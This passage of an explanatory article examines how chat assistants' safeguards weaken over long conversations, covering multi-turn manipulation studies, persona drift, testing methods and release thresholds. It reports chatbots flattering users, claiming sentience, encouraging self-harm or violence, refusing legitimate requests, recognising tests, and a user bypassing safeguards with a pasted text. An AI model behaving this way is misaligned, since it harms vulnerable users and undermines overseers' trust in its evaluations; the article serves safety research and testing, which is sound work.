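# Multi-turn manipulation of chat assistants: deployment policy, responsibility for harm and safety maintenance

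## Why long conversations weaken an assistant's safeguards

A chat assistant converses with people using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants, while companion chatbots such as Replika sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Both kinds have safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful replies, including training, filters, product rules and human review. These safeguards tend to work best at the start of a conversation. An assistant that first refuses a dangerous request may grant it many messages later, or may come to encourage something it would have discouraged earlier. Lawsuits over users' deaths have made this a legal problem as well as a technical one.

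### From context to reply

Each time a user sends a message, the company running the assistant gives the underlying model a single text called the context. It contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's earlier messages, the assistant's earlier replies and the new message. The model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the context and the tokens already written. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so by the twentieth turn the context contains nineteen of the assistant's replies, which influence the next one just as the user's messages do. A new chat starts with none of this history unless the company carries something over from earlier chats.

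Developers build the model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text enables it to continue almost any kind of writing in almost any voice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage, post-training, as teaching the model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant", through curated conversations, rewards derived from human feedback and training against a written specification. Safety training is part of this second stage. It makes refusals and warnings much more probable in the situations the developer trained for, but a different context can shift the probabilities back, because the training does not install a rule that the program looks up before answering.

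Companies therefore add further layers of protection around the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists ChatGPT's: training to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, classifiers (separate programs that score text for danger) that block replies breaking the safety rules, referrals to crisis lines, and reminders to take a break in very long sessions. Human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. OpenAI conceded that the classifiers had missed content they should have blocked, usually by underestimating its severity. Which layers exist is a business decision. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a news account on the MIT Media Lab's website, reports that safety researchers took the idea of break reminders from a study of heavy users, that some colleagues thought the study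 too small and loosely designed, and that nothing came of the idea for months, until reports of severe effects came in.

### Three ways a conversation goes wrong

In multi-turn manipulation, a user deliberately leads the assistant, over several messages, to a reply it would have refused to give if asked outright. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) by having another language model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. Safe replies became much rarer as the conversations went on, even though the simulated user needed none of the specialized attack methods known from security research.

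Conversational drift is a gradual change in an assistant's behavior that nobody intends. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary chats that ChatGPT users had agreed to share for research. The researchers wrote a code of conduct for assistants that forbids, among other things, flattery, invented human experiences and offering the assistant as a replacement for human company. They then gave models real conversations of two to five turns to answer. All 15 models tested on both conversations and single opening messages broke at least one requirement in a larger share of the conversations. Part of that rise occurs because a conversation includes several replies, each of which could break a requirement. The researchers had also selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the code and a later one broke it. A breach of the code marks behavior that earlier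 research links to risk, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

The third pattern is reinforcement of a dangerous belief or plan that the user already holds or is beginning to form. Such a user is usually not trying to defeat a safeguard and may never ask for anything that a filter would block. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers used a language model to label every message for 28 behaviors, then checked a sample of 560 labels by hand and found that 77.9% were correct.

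Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It discouraged violence in only 16.7% of its responses to the 82 messages about violence toward others. Moore and colleagues report in one passage that it encouraged violence in a third of these cases, but give the figure as 17% in another. People joined the study because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, so these percentages don't describe users in general. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

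A user who deliberately bypasses safeguards can also be someone the chatbot has misled. One of the 19 participants asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. This counts as deliberate circumvention, but the chatbot was also telling the participant that they had built a "symbolic consciousness." A company that denies responsibility because a user bypassed its protections has to account for cases like this.

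### What OpenAI has said about its own product

OpenAI has seen a similar problem in its own products, which adds weight to the evidence from laboratories and volunteers. It wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's example, an assistant correctly offers a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long time it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI promised to strengthen safeguards in long conversations and to research protection that carries over from one chat to the next.

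OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a reliability of more than 95% for its latest models on a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training in recognizing danger that builds up gradually. It also described "safety summaries", short model-written notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat for a limited time. OpenAI reported that these updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others.

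A model that already answers safely more than 95% of the time cannot improve by 50%, so the May 2026 test must have been a different and harder one. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, but whether 50% means a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, the earlier rate of safe replies on those test conversations cannot have been above two-thirds. Seven months after reporting 95% reliability, the company had therefore found a class of long conversations in which at least a third of replies had fallen short before the update. OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, so they are weak evidence about average use. In May 2026, the company itself said that recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time remains "a difficult, long-term challenge."

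### Proposed mechanisms

Researchers have proposed several mutually compatible explanations for why safeguards weaken in long conversations, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Drift away from the trained persona is the only explanation for which experimenters have reduced harmful replies by changing the suspected cause inside a model.

**Training on short examples.** Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses single harmful requests and gives feedback on isolated replies. A model trained this way gets little training in refusing at the fiftieth turn, after a long run of pleading, friendly talk and partial answers. The idea is plausible, and OpenAI's gains after training ChatGPT to use the surrounding context fit it, but they do not prove it because OpenAI revised its policies for the model at the same time. The explanation will remain a conjecture until someone trains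 two otherwise identical models, one on short and one on long conversations, and reports how well their refusals hold up.

**Uneven attention to long texts.** A language model gives different weight to different parts of its context. It does this through a calculation called attention, which decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Models also use some positions in a long text better than others, so the influence of safety instructions in a system prompt may fade when many thousands of words follow it. Lu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that models depart from a persona set in the system prompt within a few turns and traced the change to declining attention to that prompt. This finding does not establish that the same decay weakens refusals. Salmani and Lewis name uneven attention as a possible contributor to their own results but say that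 their experiments do not isolate it.

**Sycophancy** is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. It arises because developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly. Moore and colleagues found it in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in their logs according to one passage of their paper, and more than 80% according to another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages.

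A constant tendency to agree with users would affect early replies as much as late ones, so it can explain a decline only if it compounds, with each agreement encouraging the user to go a little further and the assistant then endorsing a more extreme position. The chat logs are consistent with such a loop. After either the user or the assistant expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. This is a correlation, and Moore and colleagues note that such talk may keep people in the conversation, or people who stay for hours may end up talking this way. Assistants' tendency to agree is well documented, but its role in weakening safeguards over time remains a hypothesis.

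**Drift from the trained persona.** If post-training teaches a model to play a character, the model may also slip out of character. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, looked for this inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each role to represent it as a point in a space of possible personas. The ordinary assistant sat near one extreme of the main direction along which the roles differed. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average across the roles. A reply's position on this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

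They then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user. Coding and writing help kept all three models in the assistant's range. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it, even though the simulated user didn't try to manipulate them. Messages disclosing emotions were among those that most reliably preceded the shift. This is a problem because the people who most need the safeguards write such messages.

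Distance from the assistant's range matters because it goes together with harm. The researchers put the models in various roles in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The position on the axis after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful, while some distant personas were harmless and others were not. To test for cause and effect, the researchers intervened with a method they call activation capping:

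h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at a given layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies toward the assistant's end, and τ is a floor taken from the model's typical range. Above the floor the formula changes nothing. Below it, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the activation back up. Applied across several layers of Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies to persona-based manipulation by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of general ability. (Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, puts the cut at roughly 50%.)

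The causal evidence is thinner for long conversations. The researchers replayed only a handful of staged dialogues, with the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions, "You're not losing touch with reality"; the capped version hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind; with capping, it recognized the distress. The three models are also smaller than leading commercial systems and ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many newer assistants use. Persona drift is the best supported of the mechanisms, but it is unknown how much of the failure in commercial products it accounts for.

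Once an assistant has partly answered a harmful request, that answer stays in the context from which it composes later replies, so further compliance becomes a more natural continuation than a refusal. The most suggestive evidence comes from Salmani and Lewis, who scored both sides of their simulated conversations with the same safety classifier. After the first 30 to 40 messages, the simulated user's messages had on the whole become milder, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the assistant's replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis caution, however, that a message the classifier labels safe can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly by referring back to earlier messages.

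Lu and colleagues found evidence to the contrary in simulated conversations. The content of the latest user message predicted much of where the next reply would land on the Assistant Axis (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.53 to 0.77), but almost nothing about how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The opposite pattern would be more likely if each message pushed the model further from its previous position. The model could also recover. In one staged conversation, a model playing a criminal adviser returned to the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time, although it had consistently complied before.

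The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Position on an internal axis and the safety of a reply are different measurements, and the latest message in a real conversation reflects the earlier turns, because people write in response to what the assistant has just told them. The disagreement still matters in practice. Shortening or clearing the context should help if accumulated text weakens the safeguards, but if the user's current message is the main cause, a fresh chat will go wrong again as soon as the same person resumes the subject.

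### How many people this concerns

Very long sessions are unusual. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, found that they used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. Even among the harmed users Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had only 14 messages, though the average works out at about 82 because a minority of conversations were extremely long.

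Small shares of a very large user base are still many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that appears in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The calculation is short:

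0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI gave the same share, 0.15%, for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. One person can fall into more than one group, so the shares cannot be added to get a total. OpenAI called these initial estimates that might change materially. With events this rare, a detector sensitive enough to find most real cases also flags people who are in no danger. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures.

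The 1.2 million figure counts people who showed signs of suicidal planning in conversations with an assistant, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people. It does not measure how well the assistant replied or how many people it harmed. ABC7 News came close to confusing the number of people in need with the assistant's failures when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The 9% appears to be the remainder of a 91% score on an automated test of deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI had warned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, the company reported a 65% reduction in replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards, but did not say how common such replies had been.

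### The parties involved

Several parties share responsibility for these conversations. The developer trains the model and decides how much of its safety training covers long exchanges. The platform, the company that offers the assistant to the public, writes the system prompt, chooses the filters, and sets age and session limits. It is also normally the party that can see conversations as they happen. OpenAI is both developer and platform for ChatGPT, but a small firm may run a companion chatbot on a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

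The user may be a manipulator, a person in crisis, or both. A third party who is harmed may never have used the product. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He wrote about killing the company's employees, and the chatbot responded by talking about retribution. The employees had no part in the conversation and could not have known about it. Outside regulators can demand information, set requirements and bring enforcement actions. In December 2025, 42 American state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs."

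## Testing whether safeguards last

Most safety tests score a single reply to a single harmful request. Safeguards can weaken later in a conversation, so a company that wants to vouch for its assistant has to test whole conversations. Researchers and developers have begun to do this, but their tests differ in users, conversation lengths and judges, and the scores are hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

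### Designing a test

The tester first decides which harms and which users to cover, based on the product. For medical assistants, *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that language models wrote to violate 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. For assistants that children might use, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents scenarios for ages 7 to 11, reviewed by a child psychologist, in ten categories that include bullying, online privacy and self-harm. A test of a general-purpose assistant needs a wider mix of users: people who persist in seeking something dangerous, people in distress, minors, and people with a legitimate question about a sensitive subject. The legitimate questions are needed because without them an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

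The test then needs a source for the user's messages. Liu and colleagues wrote them in advance, so every model faced the same questions, but the questions don't adapt to the assistant's replies. Arif and colleagues had a second language model play a child. That model can react to each reply but may not talk as a child would. Huang and colleagues replayed real users' conversations with ChatGPT, but the earlier replies in the context are ChatGPT's, not the tested model's, so the tested model's early mistakes can't build on each other. Human testers avoid some of these problems but are too expensive to use for thousands of long conversations.

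Testers should fix the conversation length in advance and continue past the first unsafe reply, because an assistant that recovers on the next turn is less dangerous than one that does not. Most tests are short. Liu and colleagues stopped at three turns, partly because about 74% of their generated conversations had ended or reached their harmful aim by then. Arif and colleagues used five turns, and Huang and colleagues used two to five. None of these tests is as long as the very long conversations in the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them.

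A judge must then label or score every reply. The judge can be a classifier, a general language model with written instructions, or a person. If it is automated, human reviewers should check a sample of its labels, including labels on late replies. Testers also need to repeat each conversation, because a model's replies are partly random, and it may refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next. Repeating the same wording measures this randomness, and trying new wordings shows whether the result holds when the request is phrased differently.

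Finally, the tester reports results both by turn and by conversation. The usual figure by turn is the safe-response rate, the share of replies at a given point in the conversation that the judge labels safe. The figure by conversation is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which is closer to what a user experiences. The counting method makes a large difference. In the replayed conversations of Huang and colleagues, xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the individual checks against their code of conduct, but at least one check in 39% of the conversations.

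### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis have published the longest of these tests. They gave two opening requests to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. One request was for specialized medical advice, such as medication doses, that should normally come from a professional, and the other was for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model, with different instructions, played the user. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

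Salmani and Lewis measure depth in messages, not turns. The opening request is at depth 0, the assistant's replies are at odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the assistant's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st.

The researchers ran two experiments. In the shorter one, the assistant wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, which gave 2¹¹ = 2,048 replies at the last level. They grew ten such trees for each model and request and scored every reply. The number of branches doubles with every message, so the trees could not go much deeper. In the longer experiment, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations to depth 101 for each model and request.

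| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

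Safe-response rates fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The decline began around depth 3 or 4. In every row, at least two-thirds of the total decline occurred by the sixth reply, so a six-reply test would have revealed most of it, but not its full extent. The table also understates the share of conversations that included an unsafe reply at some point. If 85% of Gemma's replies to the medical request were unsafe at depth 101, at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply, and probably more did.

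These numbers show that a steep decline is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in commercial products. The models are small, with between 3 billion and 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and they ran without the filters that a company would add. The tests also used only two opening requests. Repeating each one thousands of times gives a precise result for that request but doesn't show how the models would respond to others.

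The judge was a single automated classifier, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that other judges or human reviewers might treat partial compliance or medical information differently. A yes-or-no label also counts a dose recommendation the same as instructions for a weapon.

Each model faced a copy of itself as the simulated user, so the opponent differed between models and the table can't be used to rank the assistants. The copies had presumably kept some of their safety training, which may be one reason the simulated user's messages became milder over time. The simulated user also asked for the same forbidden thing 50 times, which few real users would do.

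Salmani and Lewis also say they did not isolate the effect of conversation length, because the number of messages, the user's persistence and the assistant's earlier concessions all increased together. A tester could separate these factors by placing the same harmful request after a short harmless conversation, a long harmless one, and a long one full of refusals.

### Shorter tests with patients, children and ordinary users

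Liu and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese. Two language models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores. The median score was about 9.5 at the first turn, 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

This test measures something different, although the decline looks the same and happens in a much shorter time. The scripts typically open with a harmless question and end with an explicitly harmful one. A high first score may therefore show only that the assistant answered an innocent question, while the later scores show how well it detects the change in the requests. Some models detected it almost every time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 at all three turns, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9.

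Models specialized for medicine did worse, with several scoring below 4 by the third turn. To test whether specialization was the cause, Liu and colleagues compared two medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from (fine-tuning is further training, here on specialist material). The smaller medical model averaged 4.50, against 5.60 for its general version, and the larger one averaged 4.85, against 6.40. Two pairs from one model family are limited evidence, but they give a company that fine-tunes a model good reason to repeat the safety tests rather than rely on the original developer's results.

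Arif and colleagues measured the quality of replies to a simulated child over five turns. An automated judge gave each reply five scores from 1 to 5, for content safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and setting boundaries. The average of the five is the quality Q. The researchers then calculated the trend across the turns and a peak drop:

peak drop = Q₁ − min(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₅)

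The largest peak drop was 0.959 points, nearly a quarter of the scale's range. This measure somewhat exaggerates decline because it compares one reply with the worst of four later ones, so a model whose quality merely varied would also show a drop. The trend, which doesn't have this flaw, was also downward for the weaker models, including Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-8B. Small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were more stable.

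The decline occurred because the models increasingly fell back on stock refusals and stopped offering emotional support as the conversations went on. They did not generally leak more harmful content, so a test that counted only harmful content would have missed this failure. Telling the model that it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11 improved its replies but did not significantly change the rate of decline.

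Huang and colleagues' test of ordinary users covers 229 conversations with 728 checks, and the researchers keep the conversations secret so that developers cannot train on them. Models that did well on opening messages mostly did well in conversations too (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order). Large exceptions included Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in conversations, mainly because they used human-like speech and flattery much more often there. Cisco, a security vendor, also reported from a study of attacks that single-turn and multi-turn tests rank models differently. A buyer who chooses a model by its single-turn score may therefore choose the wrong one.

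The results for leading commercial models in these tests are less alarming than Salmani and Lewis's results for small models, at least over three to five turns. None of the tests shows how the commercial models behave at the 50th reply.

### Results that companies publish

In October 2025, OpenAI published scores for an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. Automated graders judged its replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three subjects. On severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, 92% of replies met the company's standards, up from 27% for the August version. Compliance rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance.

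The jump from 27% to 92% partly reflects how OpenAI chose the cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report published with the model, OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. An old model will do badly on a collection of its own failures, and some of the improvement would appear even if the company ran the old model again. The score also depends heavily on the set of cases. On separate self-harm tests in the addendum, the August version had already scored 87% and 81%, compared with 77% in the main announcement.

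Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Judging by the automated scores, the improvement was larger, with failures falling by 61% to 94% depending on the subject. The two comparisons measure the new model against different older models, so they do not contradict each other, but the clinicians' figures are the more cautious estimate.

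For long conversations, OpenAI reported only a "reliability" figure of more than 95% and a chart on requests for self-harm instructions. The text does not define reliability or state how many conversations OpenAI tested or how long they were. The addendum gives scores by type of harm but not by conversation length.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes better-designed tests. In one set, on self-harm and violence, the user's intent is typically clear only from the whole conversation. In another, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts. This standard is demanding because a model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). OpenAI used attackers that it had kept out of the model's training, and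 reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both sets. However, it plots the second set of results against the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell at which turn the model starts giving unsafe help.

Anthropic also reports multi-turn tests, which show less uniform progress. In June 2026, it disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely dealt with this. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like its predecessor over several turns, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other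 recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

A published score applies only to the configuration tested. In both July and September, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the results, but a business that builds on the same model with its own system prompt does not get those instructions automatically. OpenAI, by contrast, ran many of its Astra tests on the bare model, without the classifiers and other protections in ChatGPT.

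The independent tests cover Google's models only partially. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was among the more stable models with the simulated child. On Huang and colleagues' code of conduct, Gemini-3.8-Flash ranked behind Grok-4.7, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all released in the same month, in both opening messages and longer conversations.

Comparisons over time require particular care. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied appropriately 94% of the time in multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, against 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes the improvement to updated graders. The gain is real if Anthropic scored both models with the new graders; otherwise, part of the 30-point difference comes from the change in graders. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones,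 because its policies, graders and test sets change.

### From a small failure rate to a long conversation

Suppose that an assistant fails in one reply out of a thousand. This sounds safe, but a heavy user may receive 200 replies in one long conversation. If every reply carries the same risk and failures are independent of each other, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

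So about 18% of such conversations would contain a failure. But real failures are not independent, because one unsafe reply can make the next more likely and the same user tends to return to the same subject. Some users and subjects also carry far more risk than others.

If failures within a conversation are not independent, the true figure can be much lower or much higher than 18%, depending on what the 0.1% measures. If it is the average over all replies in long conversations, a conversation of 200 replies contains 0.2 failures on average (200 × 0.001). If failures come in runs of 20, only 1% of conversations contain any, but each of those contains 20. However the failures cluster, the share of conversations affected cannot exceed 20%.

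If the 0.1% comes from a test of first replies, that ceiling no longer applies, because the risk may grow as the conversation gets longer. If it rises steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the 200th, the chance of at least one failure is about 67%, even though the single-turn test was accurate. A tester therefore has to measure the failure rate of whole conversations, because an estimate calculated from the rate for single replies could be too high or too low.

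### How much a clean result proves

A company may run its test and find no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a limit. If the failure rate per conversation is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

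The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and with none in 3,000, as high as 0.1%. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 fails, a company needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

A perfect result on 3,000 test conversations could not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which matters for a very large service. If each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT in October 2025 had one conversation of the kind tested, that rate would mean about 1,200 failed conversations a week.

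The same rule applies to the perfect first-reply scores of Salmani and Lewis. Each tree in their shorter experiment has two first replies, so ten trees give 20. A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14% (the approximation gives 15%). The later rates are based on far more replies, and the decline is much too large for sampling error to explain.

In the formula, n is the number of independent conversations, not replies. If a company tests 60 conversations of 50 replies each, n is 60 rather than 3,000, and the limit on the failure rate per conversation is 5%. Running one scenario 3,000 times only sets a limit for that scenario. The conversations must also resemble those the company wants to know about. People in crisis are a tiny fraction of everyday users, so finding no failures in everyday chats is weak evidence that the safeguards work for them. Testers need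 a separate and sufficiently large sample for each high-risk group.

### Errors by the judge

The rule of three also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. False alarms inflate the measured failure rate, especially when real failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will flag 90 unsafe replies and 999 safe ones. The measured failure rate is then about eleven times the true one, and only 8% of the flags are correct. Human reviewers therefore have to read the flagged replies and a random sample of those that passed.

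Automated judges are better at ranking models than at judging single replies. The two judges that Liu and colleagues used agreed only moderately on individual replies (a correlation of 0.64) but almost perfectly on the average scores of the 22 models (0.975), because errors on single replies tend to cancel out. Huang and colleagues' main judge was a Claude model, and the models it scored included other Claude models, which is an obvious conflict of interest. They repeated the scoring of opening messages with judges from OpenAI and Google and got nearly the same ranking. This is reassuring for a buyer comparing models, but less so for a company deciding whether a particular failure rate is acceptable, since judges can agree on the order of the models and all be too lenient.

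Arif and colleagues chose their judge partly for its consistency and cost. It was also stricter than the six alternatives they compared, but they note that strictness is not evidence of accuracy, and they had not calibrated its scores against human experts' scores. Human experts also disagree with each other. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. On such a subject, a difference of two or three points between models may mean very little.

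In a long conversation, a judge given only the latest reply can miss what the reply refers to, while one given the whole exchange may misjudge a harmless answer because earlier messages were hostile in tone. A tester can score a sample both ways and have people review the cases where the labels differ.

### Unrealistic users

A language model instructed to play a distressed teenager may not do so convincingly. Arif and colleagues had three people review 100 messages from their simulated child. The reviewers found 70% clearly child-like, 26% child-like with minor problems and 4% not child-like. Few published tests include such a review, although it takes little work. The researchers had also altered the model internally to stop it from refusing to play the child. Any tester who simulates users with a safety-trained model may face such refusals.

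Collections of real conversations are more realistic but leave out important groups. The one that Huang and colleagues used excludes conversations flagged as toxic and those identified as coming from minors. The people in it shared their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, which people in a severe crisis may be less likely to do.

Another weakness of artificial conversations is that the tested model may recognize them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had recognized a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication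 of whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The audits cover many kinds of misbehavior and don't test conversations with vulnerable users, but they suggest that a good score on staged conversations could overstate safety in real ones, and that companies should compare results from both wherever they can lawfully study real traffic.

### Excessive refusal

An assistant can also raise its safety score by refusing legitimate requests. A nurse asking about a maximum dose, a novelist writing about a murder and a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide all use words that appear in harmful conversations. If the assistant turns them away, they go without help, and a person in distress may take a stock refusal as a rejection. When Arif and colleagues put single questions from children to 13 models without any hint of the user's age, 84% of the replies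 about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A simple safety classifier could have rated many of these refusals as safe.

Developers have begun to publish results on both sides of this trade-off. OpenAI plots how often its models handle harmful requests safely against how helpful they are on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Liu and colleagues used questions from Japan's medical licensing examination to measure helpfulness. This is a weaker check, because a model can answer an exam question correctly and still refuse to give a patient the same information.

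Excessive refusal, like unsafe compliance, can build up over a conversation. Testers can measure it by pairing each harmful conversation with a legitimate one of the same length and subject, in similar words, and reporting the wrongful-refusal rate at each turn beside the safe-response rate. An update that raises the safe-response rate at the 50th reply from 60% to 95% creates a new problem if it also makes the assistant refuse half of the legitimate requests at that point.

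## Deciding what to release, to whom and with what limits

An assistant that handles 97% of difficult conversations safely may be good enough for a recipe website but not for a service for teenagers in crisis. Before release, a company has to decide how often it will tolerate each kind of failure and who can stop the launch if the assistant does worse. It can also set limits, such as a cap on conversation length or a minimum age, though these may not work.

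### From a test score to a decision

A threshold is the highest failure rate the company will accept. Each harm needs its own threshold because an average hides the worst result. For example, an assistant that scores 99% on privacy and 75% on suicide averages 87%. The company should set its thresholds before it sees the results, while nobody knows which figures would allow the launch.

It should then compare each threshold with the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, which can be well above the rate it observed. Suppose the company accepts one failed conversation in 1,000 on suicide and self-harm, and finds one failure in 3,000 test conversations. The observed rate of 0.03% looks comfortable. But the rule of three covers only tests with no failures, so the limit has to come from the chance of seeing at most one:

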